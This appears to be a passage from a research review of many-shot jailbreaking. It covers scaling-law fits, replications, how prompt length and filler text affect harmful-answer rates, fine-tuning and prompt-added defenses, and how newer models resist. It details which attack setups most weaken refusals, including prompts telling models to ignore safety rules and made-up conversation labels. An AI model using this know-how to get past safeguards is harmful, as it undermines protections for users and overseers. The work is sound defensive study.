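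| C | α | NLL after one demonstration | Demonstrations for an NLL of 0.5 | Demonstrations for an NLL of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 64 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 4,096 | 65,536 |

Doubling C makes the behavior about 55 times less likely after one demonstration, but only multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by four. Halving α doesn't change the likelihood after one demonstration, but squares the number needed. At 100 tokens per demonstration, a million-token window would hold the 4,096 demonstrations in the last row but not the 65,536. Because the two parameters have these different effects, Anil and colleagues tracked them separately when they tested whether fine-tuning protects a model.

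K also limits how high the typical probability can rise. If K were 1 for the one-word answer, the limit would be about 37%, however long the prompt. For longer answers, a high K doesn't mean the model is safe. There are many ways to word a harmful answer, so any particular wording can remain very unlikely even when the model is certain to give some harmful answer.

The formula breaks down when there are no demonstrations, because n^(−α) becomes infinite. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried a bounded version,

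NLL(n) = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

where n_c is roughly the number of demonstrations at which the curve starts to bend downward. This version also fitted well with few demonstrations, but it has an extra parameter, which makes a good fit easier to achieve.

#### Are larger models more affected?

Anil and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations, and their NLL fell faster, with a higher α. A model that learns better from its prompt may therefore also be easier to override.

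This pattern doesn't always hold. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the same α fit the results at every size on two harmless tests, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. On these tests, larger models had a lower K but didn't learn faster from the prompt. The same formula didn't fit the results on the psychopathy questions, so the effect of size seems to depend on the task.

### Replications with shorter prompts

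In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B with at most 128 yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether the model would make a given statement, and the demonstrated answers all matched one persona. Some personas were malevolent, while others were not necessarily harmful but still unlikely after post-training, such as one that believes life has no meaning.

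The probability of an answer that fitted the persona rose along an S-shaped curve, which the researchers described by the log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P):

log-odds = b + γ · n^δ

Here b reflects how unlikely the behavior is at the start, γ is the strength of the evidence from the demonstrations, and δ is below 1 because each new demonstration adds less than the one before. In an invented example with b = −7, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the probability of the behavior is 0.1% with no demonstrations, 5% after 16, 50% after 49 and 95% after 100. Evidence that builds up steadily can therefore produce what looks like a sudden change in behavior.

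This experiment largely rules out general failure as the explanation. In each set, half of the statements called for "yes" and half for "no", so a model that was confused or always said "yes" would match the persona about half the time. With many demonstrations, Llama matched it nearly all the time, even though 128 short questions fill only a small part of its context window. The formula also fitted a test in which the demonstrations gave sentiment labels new meanings. But saying "yes" to an unpleasant statement is a much smaller departure from training than writing dangerous instructions.

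The S-shaped curve and the power law can look similar over the tested range, but in the S-shaped model the NLL eventually falls faster than any power law. A forecast for thousands of demonstrations therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula.

Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024), in *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, repeated the harmful-help experiment in Italian on six open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 68% with one demonstration to 84% with 32. The high starting point means these models had little trained resistance to override in Italian. The NLL fell in all six models, with diminishing returns. Gemma 2B gave fewer unsafe answers after 32 demonstrations than after 16, only because it had begun to produce nonsense, which the classifier counted as safe.

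Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for the effect in the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They recorded how the models represented a harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations. With each increase, the representation moved further from the region where harmful requests normally lie and closer to that of harmless ones. Sixteen demonstrations use only a small part of either model's context window.

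But a shift in the representation doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Another team found no harmful answers from the same two models after 16 demonstrations with a neutral instruction, although it used different requests.

### The case for length

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argued in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the length of the prompt matters most and the content of the demonstrations matters very little. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text, then asked 50 clearly harmful questions. Their main tests covered six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion weights.

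With a neutral instruction and harmful demonstrations, the models gave almost no harmful answers until the context window was nearly full. The rate of harmful answers rose from 4% after 256 demonstrations to 78% after 512 in Llama 3.1 70B, and from 10% to 92% in Qwen2.5 7B. It rose to 22% in Qwen2.5 14B and stayed below 5% in the other three models. Meta had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, which may be one reason some Llama models had low rates.

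For the remaining tests, Sangyeop Kim and colleagues replaced the neutral instruction with one telling the model to ignore its safety rules. They then varied the length of the demonstrations. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Average length of a demonstration | Harmful answers after 128 demonstrations | Harmful answers with the window full |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 92% | 92% (128 demonstrations) |
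| 256 tokens | 4% | 87% (512 demonstrations) |
| 64 tokens | 2% | 64% (2,048 demonstrations) |

The same number of demonstrations could therefore have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on how much of the window they filled. But the longer demonstrations also contained much more harmful text, so this test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

Filling the window with harmless text is more informative. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers at about 128,000 tokens:

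| Text filling the window | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful demonstrations | 87 | 85 |
| Varied harmless demonstrations | 71 | 33 |
| One harmful demonstration, repeated | 4 | 79 |
| One harmless demonstration, repeated | 8 | 85 |
| Essays | 68 | 15 |
| Meaningless text | 18 | 95 |

Harmful demonstrations aren't needed to override trained behavior, since Llama gave more harmful answers after meaningless pseudo-Latin than after hundreds of harmful examples. But length alone isn't enough. Prompts with the six different fillings were all about equally long, yet the rate of harmful answers ranged from 4% to 87% in Qwen and from 15% to 95% in Llama. In the other four models, no filling produced a rate above 27%.

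A longer prompt didn't always have more effect, either. With essays, Llama's rate rose from 3% at 512 tokens to 91% at 8,192, then fell to 15% at about 131,000. Sangyeop Kim and colleagues found that harmful answers often became more common after the first few demonstrations, then less common, and in some models common again near the limit of the context window. Neither a power law nor a steady decline in attention predicts this pattern.

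#### What this means for learning from demonstrations

The results with essays and meaningless text are a problem for the view that override is always learned from the demonstrations, because these texts demonstrate nothing. So a rise in harmful answers as a prompt grows doesn't by itself show learning. However, the experiments used these texts only together with the instruction to ignore safety rules, so they show that unrelated text can make such an instruction more effective, but not that it can weaken a refusal on its own.

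The results with harmless demonstrations are easier to reconcile with learning. One harmless question and answer, about 250 tokens long, raised Llama 3.1 70B's rate of harmful answers from 3% to 83%. A prompt that short can't have exceeded the model's capacity. More plausibly, the example showed an assistant answering a question under the instruction to ignore its rules, and the model continued to answer. Harmless demonstrations are therefore not a neutral control, because they also show a model that never refuses.

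In some models, the content of the demonstrations clearly mattered. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful answers 31% of the time after 512 varied harmful demonstrations, compared with 0.8% after 512 copies of a single harmful demonstration and 3% after copies of a harmless one. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B also gave more harmful answers after harmful demonstrations than after harmless ones, as expected if it was learning from them. The instruction-tuned version did the reverse, so post-training may have trained it to resist openly harmful examples.

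Sangyeop Kim and colleagues also criticized the use of NLL. In Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily as demonstrations accumulated, while the share of harmful answers stayed near zero. This could still be the early part of an override, because the researchers set the models to always choose the most probable token. A harmful answer could become a thousand times more likely and still not appear until it overtook the refusal. But NLL can also fall because the model has picked up the style and format of the answers, while its tendency to refuse is unchanged. Bigelow and colleagues' results are easier to interpret because they used one-word answers, which avoid this problem.

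### What long prompts do by themselves

If length alone weakened refusals, padding a prompt with unrelated text should make models refuse less. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested this on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They added up to 200,000 random tokens to harmful and harmless tasks, and sometimes more. The effect differed from model to model:

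- **GPT-4.1 nano** refused more often. Its refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%.
- **Grok 4 Fast** refused less often. It started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about half the original rate according to its results section.
- **GPT-5** kept refusing at a high rate throughout the harmful tests.

Fewer refusals did not lead to more successful harm. Grok 4 Fast's score at 200,000 tokens fell to zero even on harmless tasks, so it had lost most of its ability to do any task. GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless tasks fell by half. Override differs because the model remains capable and uses its ability to carry out the demonstrated behavior.

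*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) also found that models can become less willing to answer as prompts grow. Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of questions that rest on a false assumption when the prompt was 2,000 tokens long, and 89.6% when it was 128,000. These refusals were unrelated to safety, but they show that longer prompts don't always make a model more compliant.

A longer prompt can also hide what a model is learning from its demonstrations. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) padded a prompt with copies of one good demonstration, which added length without changing the quality of the example. Accuracy fell below what it was with no demonstrations. So when a model's behavior stops changing after a few hundred demonstrations, it may have learned all it can from them, or it may still be learning while the growing length makes it worse at using what it has learned.

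### How to separate the two explanations

The definition of override requires a comparison with other text of the same length. Ideally, the comparison text would also have the same number of questions and answers and differ only in the behavior shown. For harmful requests, the assistant would refuse in the comparison text.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, worked out what learning predicts when a prompt mixes the two kinds. Their theory treats every demonstration as evidence for either a harmful or a safe mode of behavior. If a prompt has k demonstrations and a share r of them are harmful, then

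log-odds of the harmful mode = L₀ + k · (r · u − (1 − r) · v)

L₀ is the starting value, u is the average evidence from a harmful demonstration, and v is the average evidence from a safe one. Suppose L₀ is −6, u and v are both 0.1, and k is 100. The probability of the harmful mode is 98% if all the demonstrations are harmful, 27% if three quarters are, and 0.2% if half are. If only length mattered, the probability would be the same in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues report that several models that take both images and text behaved as the theory predicts. This supports the view that those models learn from the demonstrations, though the result may not extend to hundreds of demonstrations.

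An even clearer test would use a harmless default, such as answering English questions in English. Researchers could fill the same number of tokens with English questions answered in French, German or English, or with unrelated essays, and give no instruction about language. If the model learns from the demonstrations, it should switch to French after the French answers and to German after the German ones, and stay with English otherwise. If length merely weakens the default, the language of the model's errors should not depend on the language of the demonstrations. Researchers could also repeat the test with short and long answers to separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from that of the number of tokens, and end each prompt with a few ordinary questions to check whether the model can still answer well at that length.

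## What post-training changes and what it leaves

Post-training can protect a model from many-shot override by lowering the initial probability of the unwanted behavior or by reducing how much demonstrations raise it. In the power law NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K, where NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the behavior and n is the number of demonstrations, C mostly reflects the initial probability and α reflects the effect of further demonstrations. Raising C only delays override, while reducing α to zero would prevent it.

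### Which part of the power law moved

Anil and colleagues fitted the power law at several points during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training raised C, so insults and deceptive answers became less likely when the prompt contained no demonstrations. But α did not fall, so adding demonstrations still lowered the NLL as quickly as before.

A higher C gives some protection, because the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to C^(1/α) when K is 0. That might be enough for a model with a short context window. But Claude Fable 5.1's million-token window is about 490 times as long as GPT-3's, and with an α of 0.5, C would have to rise 22-fold to compensate. Anil and colleagues also found that combining demonstrations with another kind of jailbreak could undo some of the increase in C.

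They then trained models directly against many-shot prompts. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested the model with up to 30. C rose again and α hardly changed. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations. The result was the same, even when they varied the share of these prompts in the training mix. K also changed little.

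After enough supervised fine-tuning, demonstrations of harmless answers no longer made harmless answers more likely, because the model already gave them without demonstrations. Demonstrations of harmful answers still made harmful answers more likely. The model had thoroughly learned its new default without losing its ability to pick up a different behavior from the prompt.

Anil and colleagues concluded that more of the same training would not stop override at every prompt length, but left open whether a different kind of fine-tuning could.

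### The Bayesian scaling law

The power law doesn't explain why training should raise C and leave α unchanged. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a different curve from Bayes' rule, with terms that are easier to interpret. The paper's ideal predictor assigns probabilities to several sources that could have produced the prompt. Each demonstration shifts probability toward the sources most likely to have produced it, and the predictor averages over all the sources to make its next prediction.

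With one source for the demonstrated behavior (+) and one for everything else (−), the probability of another example of the behavior after n demonstrations is

p(n) = (ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn))

- **The priors, ρ₊ and ρ₋,** are the probabilities of the two sources before any demonstrations.
- **The per-example probabilities, P₊ and P₋,** are the chances that each source would produce a given example of the behavior.
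- **The efficiency, K,** is the number of Bayesian updates that one demonstration is worth. It can exceed 1 if demonstrations are long or informative, and has nothing to do with the K in the power law.

The odds that the prompt comes from the + source are simpler:

odds after n demonstrations = (ρ₊/ρ₋) · (P₊/P₋)^(Kn)

Setting the odds to 1 gives the number of demonstrations needed for even odds:

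n = ln(ρ₋/ρ₊) / (K · ln(P₊/P₋))

The denominator is the evidence from one demonstration, like u in the formula for prompts that mix harmful and safe demonstrations.

#### A worked example

Suppose P₊ is 0.9, P₋ is 0.1 and K is 1, so each demonstration is nine times as likely under the + source as under the − source. If the prior on the + source is 0.1, its odds start at 1 to 9, and one demonstration makes them even. If the prior is one in a million, reaching even odds takes about 6.3 demonstrations. Making the + source 100,000 times less likely therefore adds only about five demonstrations.

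Weaker evidence stretches this out:

| Likelihood ratio, P₊/P₋ | Demonstrations for even odds, prior 0.1 | Demonstrations for even odds, prior one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 | 5.4 | 34 |
| 1.1 | 23 | 145 |
| 1.01 | 221 | 1,388 |

Halving K would double every number in the table, and lowering the prior from one in a million to one in a trillion would roughly double them too. If post-training changes only the prior, a long enough prompt can always reverse its effect. To prevent that, training has to bring the likelihood ratio down to 1 or the efficiency down to 0. Training could also make P₊ very small, which would limit the probability of the behavior even when the odds strongly favor the + source.

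### Fine-tuning models on artificial data

To find out which terms post-training changes, Arora and colleagues first used artificial data from five hidden Markov models, random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. They pretrained small GPT-2-style networks, the largest with 16 layers and 114 million weights. Each training document came from one of the five processes, which were equally common. The prompts contained short sequences from a single process, and networks with at least three layers learned from these examples.

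The fitted terms were plausible. The priors were roughly equal, matching the training data, and the efficiency generally rose with example length.

The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on just one process, with 1% to 100% of the amount of data in five passes through the pretraining set. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, which was greater for larger networks, the prior shifted abruptly toward that process. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly affected the prior but had little effect on the per-example probabilities, which took more data to change.

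They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO). The preferred output in each pair came from the favored process and the rejected one from any of the other four. DPO changed the per-example probabilities of all the processes, so it affected what the networks had learned about each process as well as the prior. It also made the networks worse at predicting the favored process. This is a known problem with DPO, which rewards a larger gap between the probabilities of the two outputs, even if both become less likely.

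If language models respond in the same way, both the amount and the method of post-training matter. InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% as much compute as its pretraining, which is closer to the light fine-tuning that mainly changed the prior. Developers may now use a larger share. It is also unclear how far results from five artificial processes apply to a model's conduct, because refusing a request and helping with it draw on much of the same knowledge.

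### Llama before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues fitted their law to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests included reasoning questions, yes-or-no questions about unwanted personality traits, and harmful requests. The researchers used only the first 90% of each context window because many models performed worse near the end.

Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had a lower prior for harmful help and for all three personality traits tested. With enough demonstrations, though, the estimated probability of the unwanted source still rose close to its maximum in both versions. They concluded that instruction tuning had made the behavior less likely at the start but no harder to learn from the prompt. The result is more striking because Meta had trained Llama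 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking.

This conclusion depends on the Bayesian law being the right description, but other curves fit the data about equally well. The table shows each curve's typical error as a fraction of the average probability. The logistic curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of n.

| Curve | Artificial data, fitted to all points | Artificial data, forecast from the first 5% | Seven language models |
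|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian law made the best forecasts on artificial data, but most of the differences on language models were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. After DPO, all four curves fitted less well, so the estimated terms are also less reliable.

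The researchers also measured the errors on probabilities rather than on NLL. A rise in probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 hardly affects the error, but it may be an early stage of override. The table is therefore weak evidence about how override begins.

Anil and colleagues used a power law and Arora and colleagues used a Bayesian formula, on different models. Both found that post-training lowered the starting probability of unwanted behavior, but that demonstrations in the prompt still raised it. This shared finding is more convincing than either formula.

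### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B. Panickssery also co-wrote the 2024 study. The two fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that contained 8 to 65 demonstrations and were followed by an appropriate reply. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number patterns, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

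They also tested input sanitization, in which the operator removes the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An attacker can still imitate a conversation with made-up labels, so half of the many-shot training prompts used such labels.

The next table shows the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after 48 demonstrations, or 28 in the third set of harmful requests:

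| Demonstrated behavior | Original model | Sanitization only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help, first set | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful help, second set | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful help, third set | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Fine-tuning also flattened the NLL curve. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further demonstrations no longer made an insult more likely. But on the first set of harmful requests, the slope was still −0.011 after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that override would begin for these requests at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. This was four times the longest prompt they could test, but only about 3% of a million-token window.

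Sanitization worked well against harmful requests, but its benefit may not carry over to larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because Llama 3.1 8B was bad at recognizing a conversation with unfamiliar labels. On Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues found that unusual labels left α about the same and seemed to make override easier, possibly because safety training had covered only the standard format.

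#### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their fine-tuned model's generalization to the made-up labels in its training data. They say that without these labels, the model did not generalize beyond its training set.

The length of the training prompts may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on at most 48, so no test prompt had more demonstrations than the longest training prompt.

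The Bayesian law suggests why this could make a difference. If the prior for the unwanted source is one in a million and each demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the chance of that source after ten demonstrations is still only about 1 in 17,000. Training on such prompts would correct almost nothing, even though the model is still learning from the demonstrations. After 50 demonstrations, the odds are about 640 to 1 in favor of the unwanted source, so training would push strongly toward reducing the effect of each demonstration. Researchers could test this explanation by fine-tuning some copies of a model on short prompts and others on long prompts, then comparing them on prompts longer than either.

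#### The cost of fine-tuning

Anil and colleagues had worried that removing override would damage other in-context learning. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this by asking models to work out from examples alone how to turn zeros and ones into the words "even" and "odd". The original and fine-tuned models did about equally well. This is encouraging, but the task is simple and does not conflict with any trained behavior.

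Most other tests also showed little harm. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which was not a significant difference. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two models' replies to ordinary conversations side by side, it rated the original's better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 22% of the time. The fine-tuned model had lost some of its explanatory style. The researchers expect more varied training conversations to reduce this problem.

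They also tried training the model to predict the bad answers inside the many-shot prompts, hoping it would learn to distinguish the imitation assistant from itself. This flattened the curve considerably, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning to behave badly.

### Adding safety text to the prompt

An operator who can't retrain a model can still add text to its prompt. Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 with 205 demonstrations of deception. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt only reduced harmful answers from 61% to 54%. Warnings before and after the prompt reduced them to 2%, but the researchers did not measure how the warnings affected ordinary use.

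Kejia Chen and colleagues added just one demonstration, a harmful request with a refusal, after the user's final request. They reported these percentages of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | No defense | One safety demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 |

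The paper reports these results for 32 harmful demonstrations. But in a separate test of prompt length, it reports the same undefended rates for Llama at 64 demonstrations and Qwen at 256, so the compared rates may not all come from prompts of the same length. With the defense, the rates stayed at about 4% or lower from 32 to 256 demonstrations in Llama, Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

The position of the safety demonstration made a large difference. In Llama, the rate was 58.0% when it came at the start, 42.5% in the middle and 4.2% at the end. If every demonstration counted equally, one refusal would offset only about one harmful answer, wherever it appeared. Kejia Chen and colleagues argue that a refusal has an unusually strong effect on a safety-trained model, but this doesn't explain why it works so much better at the end. The model may give more weight to recent text, or it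 may treat the last example more as a reminder than as evidence. Either would also help explain why refusals at the start had so little effect on Claude 2.0.

The drawbacks were small in their tests. The added text took about 0.05 seconds to process, and Llama's average score on tests of general and long-context ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6. On one set of harmless requests, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. On another, Qwen's rose from 1.6% to 3.2%.

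More safety demonstrations can lower a model's scores further. When Zhang and colleagues added eight to every prompt, the average scores of three Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text, fell by 1.7 to 3.1 points. They then added the demonstrations only when a separate detector was unsure whether a prompt was harmful. Prompts that looked safe went through unchanged, and the system could refuse those that looked clearly harmful. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this lowered the success rate of text attacks from 53% to 24%, while the average score fell only from 72.1 to 71.5.

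These additions do not change the trained disposition. They protect people who use the model through an operator's service, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave them out.

### How current models stand

Newer models seem to resist plain harmful demonstrations much better than Claude 2.0 did. The undefended rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far below the rates Anil and colleagues found with long prompts. But in Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, harmful answers still became more common as prompts grew, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% after 256 demonstrations.

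Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, found that GPT-5.4 gave no harmful answers when prompted with a few plain harmful questions and answers. This is good evidence of resistance to short prompts, but even Claude 2.0 gave almost no harmful answers after eight demonstrations, so we can infer little from this result about prompts with hundreds.

*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) reports that plain prompts with 256 demonstrations never succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol because filters outside the model blocked them. A block stops someone using the service as effectively as a refusal would, but the result doesn't show how the model itself would have responded.

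Other evidence suggests that 2026 models can still learn harmful behavior from a prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that twelve demonstrations raised the rate of harmful answers to text prompts from 11% to 47% in GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% in Gemini 3.5. They had altered the demonstrations to strengthen their effect, so these rates don't apply to unaltered ones. GPT-5.4's rate also depended on how many of the demonstrations were harmful. With eight demonstrations in every prompt, the rate was 12% when a quarter of them were harmful and 36% when all of them were.

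OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories (extended sequences of messages and actions). OpenAI attributes this partly to new safety training techniques. The overview gives no results for many-shot prompts, and a long trajectory doesn't necessarily contain the demonstrations of harmful behavior that those prompts rely on.

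A model that resists plain demonstrations may still be vulnerable to other attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and reported that the strongest attackers could still get past deployed safeguards.

It is unclear whether the newer models have only a lower prior or also learn less from each demonstration. In either case, a model would give almost no harmful answers in a test of moderate length, but only the second would keep protecting it as prompts grew. Researchers could distinguish the two by measuring how the NLL of a harmful answer changes with the number of demonstrations. Outsiders often can't do this for commercial models, because many services don't provide the necessary token probabilities.

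## Whether bursty text explains overridden behavior

The case for a link between bursty pretraining text and many-shot override rests on five premises:

1. Pretraining text is bursty.
2. Burstiness strengthens in-context learning.
3. A model that is better at in-context learning defers more to its prompt when the prompt conflicts with its weights.
4. What holds for conflicts over labels and facts also holds for trained dispositions, such as refusing harmful requests.
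5. The effect of the text survives post-training and larger scale.

If any premise fails, burstiness could still contribute to override, but this argument would not show that it does. The least secure steps are the one from being able to use context to deferring to it, and the one from deferring on facts to deferring on conduct.

### From bursty text to in-context learning

The best evidence that text is bursty comes from Church's news stories, where a surname that had appeared once was far more likely than usual to appear again. A pretraining corpus also contains code, product pages and forum threads, which he did not measure. But Altmann and colleagues found similar clustering in an online discussion group, and tokens repeat even more often in The Pile, a mixed training collection, than in web text. Clustering almost certainly exists across a whole corpus, though its exact strength is unknown.

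The clearest evidence that burstiness strengthens in-context learning comes from the 2022 experiments of Chan and colleagues, who varied the share of bursty sequences directly. However, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* points out that their bursty sequences increased both how often an image recurred and how consistently it appeared with the same label. In artificial text, no induction heads formed when tokens repeated often but were not reliably followed by the same token.

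This objection limits the premise but does not refute it. Natural repetition is often reliable. For example, "Noriega" usually follows "Manuel". Musat and colleagues derived a training signal for copying that grows in proportion to the number of relevant repeats. Breaking the parallel structures in GPT-2's training text also roughly halved the amount by which its in-context accuracy exceeded chance. The safer claim is therefore that repetition strengthens in-context learning when it helps to predict what comes next.

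### Does better in-context learning mean more deference?

The best evidence that the two rise together comes from Shi and colleagues, who improved both by grouping related web pages in a training window. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) found a similar link without retraining in *Harnessing the Unseen*. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they used a method called STRING to replace long encoded distances between tokens with shorter ones that are common in training. The models became better at finding answers in long prompts. But when the prompt held only irrelevant text, they became worse at questions they could answer from memory, because they tended to take a wrong answer from that text.

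But ability and deference don't always change together. Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels but less likely to follow swapped ones. How often a single model follows a false statement can also range from almost never to almost always, even though its ability is fixed.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, showed this with five models and 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. Each question came with a sentence that gave a false answer. The questions formed three equal groups according to how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, a rough guide to how often a model met the fact in training. The experiment had three main setups:

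- **False sentence alone:** the model read the sentence and then the question.
- **After its own answer:** the model answered the question, then read that a new source disagreed, followed by the false sentence and the question again.
- **Own knowledge:** the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer about the most-viewed subjects, in percent. The last column covers only 33 questions.

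| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 94.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 43.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 53.8 | 27.3 |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. How well a model had learned the facts also mattered. After first answering on its own, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 94.6% of questions about the least-viewed subjects, compared with 71.0% for the most-viewed.

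The first column overstates deference, because the models often had no correct answer to give up. GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the 450 questions correctly without a document, and the other models did worse. When reminded of its earlier answer in a variant of the test, Llama gave the false answer to 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

In the second column, the false sentence competes with both the model's memory and its own earlier answer, which is by then part of the prompt. Jeripity Venkata argues that a real earlier turn creates more competition than a reminder. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.2% of the time after a reminder and 84.0% when its answer stood in an earlier turn. But only the version with a real turn said that a new source disagreed, so the wording may account for some of the gap. If earlier turns do carry extra weight, that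 would help explain many-shot override, because the demonstrations usually appear as the assistant's own earlier answers.

Telling a model to answer from its own knowledge doesn't always stop it from following a passage that contradicts that knowledge. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 was given this instruction for multiple-choice questions. It chose its usual answer 89.2% of the time when the accompanying passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.5 may have resisted contradiction better in Jeripity Venkata's test because the prompt warned of errors and the contradiction was a single sentence with no supporting text.

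The form of the question can decide whether a model favors the true answer over a false claim in its prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 open models on false claims about capitals and other facts. Qwen3 14B never favored the true capital when the usual question followed the false claim, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt instead ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course".

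These results show that no single number describes a model's deference, but they don't refute the premise. Shi and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and varied the training text, so the wording of the prompts can't explain the difference they found. A plain many-shot prompt also contains no instruction about which source to trust, so the outcome depends on the model's default.

A more serious problem is that the ability to learn in context doesn't by itself make a model favor the prompt over its memory. In the experiments with 50,000 invented people, occasional contradictions in the training text were enough to make a network rely on its memory of common people, though it could still use the prompt for new ones. How much a model defers to the prompt also depends on whether following the context over memory helped it predict the training text.

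### From facts to conduct

Anil and colleagues found that harmful answers and harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve as demonstrations accumulate, and Bigelow and colleagues fitted one formula to both personas and redefined labels. These results are the best reasons to think that a single mechanism handles both labels and trained dispositions. Kejia Chen and colleagues similarly describe many-shot jailbreaking as implicit optimization, in which the demonstrations affect the model somewhat like a short round of training, though the weights stay fixed.

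But conflicts over facts seem to respond differently to repetition, prompt length and model size.

#### Repeating a claim

When a prompt repeats a false claim word for word, the effect soon levels off. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Pythia models of every size favored the false answer 85% to 97% of the time after a second copy of a claim about a capital, and four or eight copies added little.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, proved that a limit must exist under certain assumptions. Their prompt consists of a question, N identical copies of a claim, and a cue for the answer. At the cue, an attention head outputs

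Σ exp(sₜ) · vₜ / Σ exp(sₜ)

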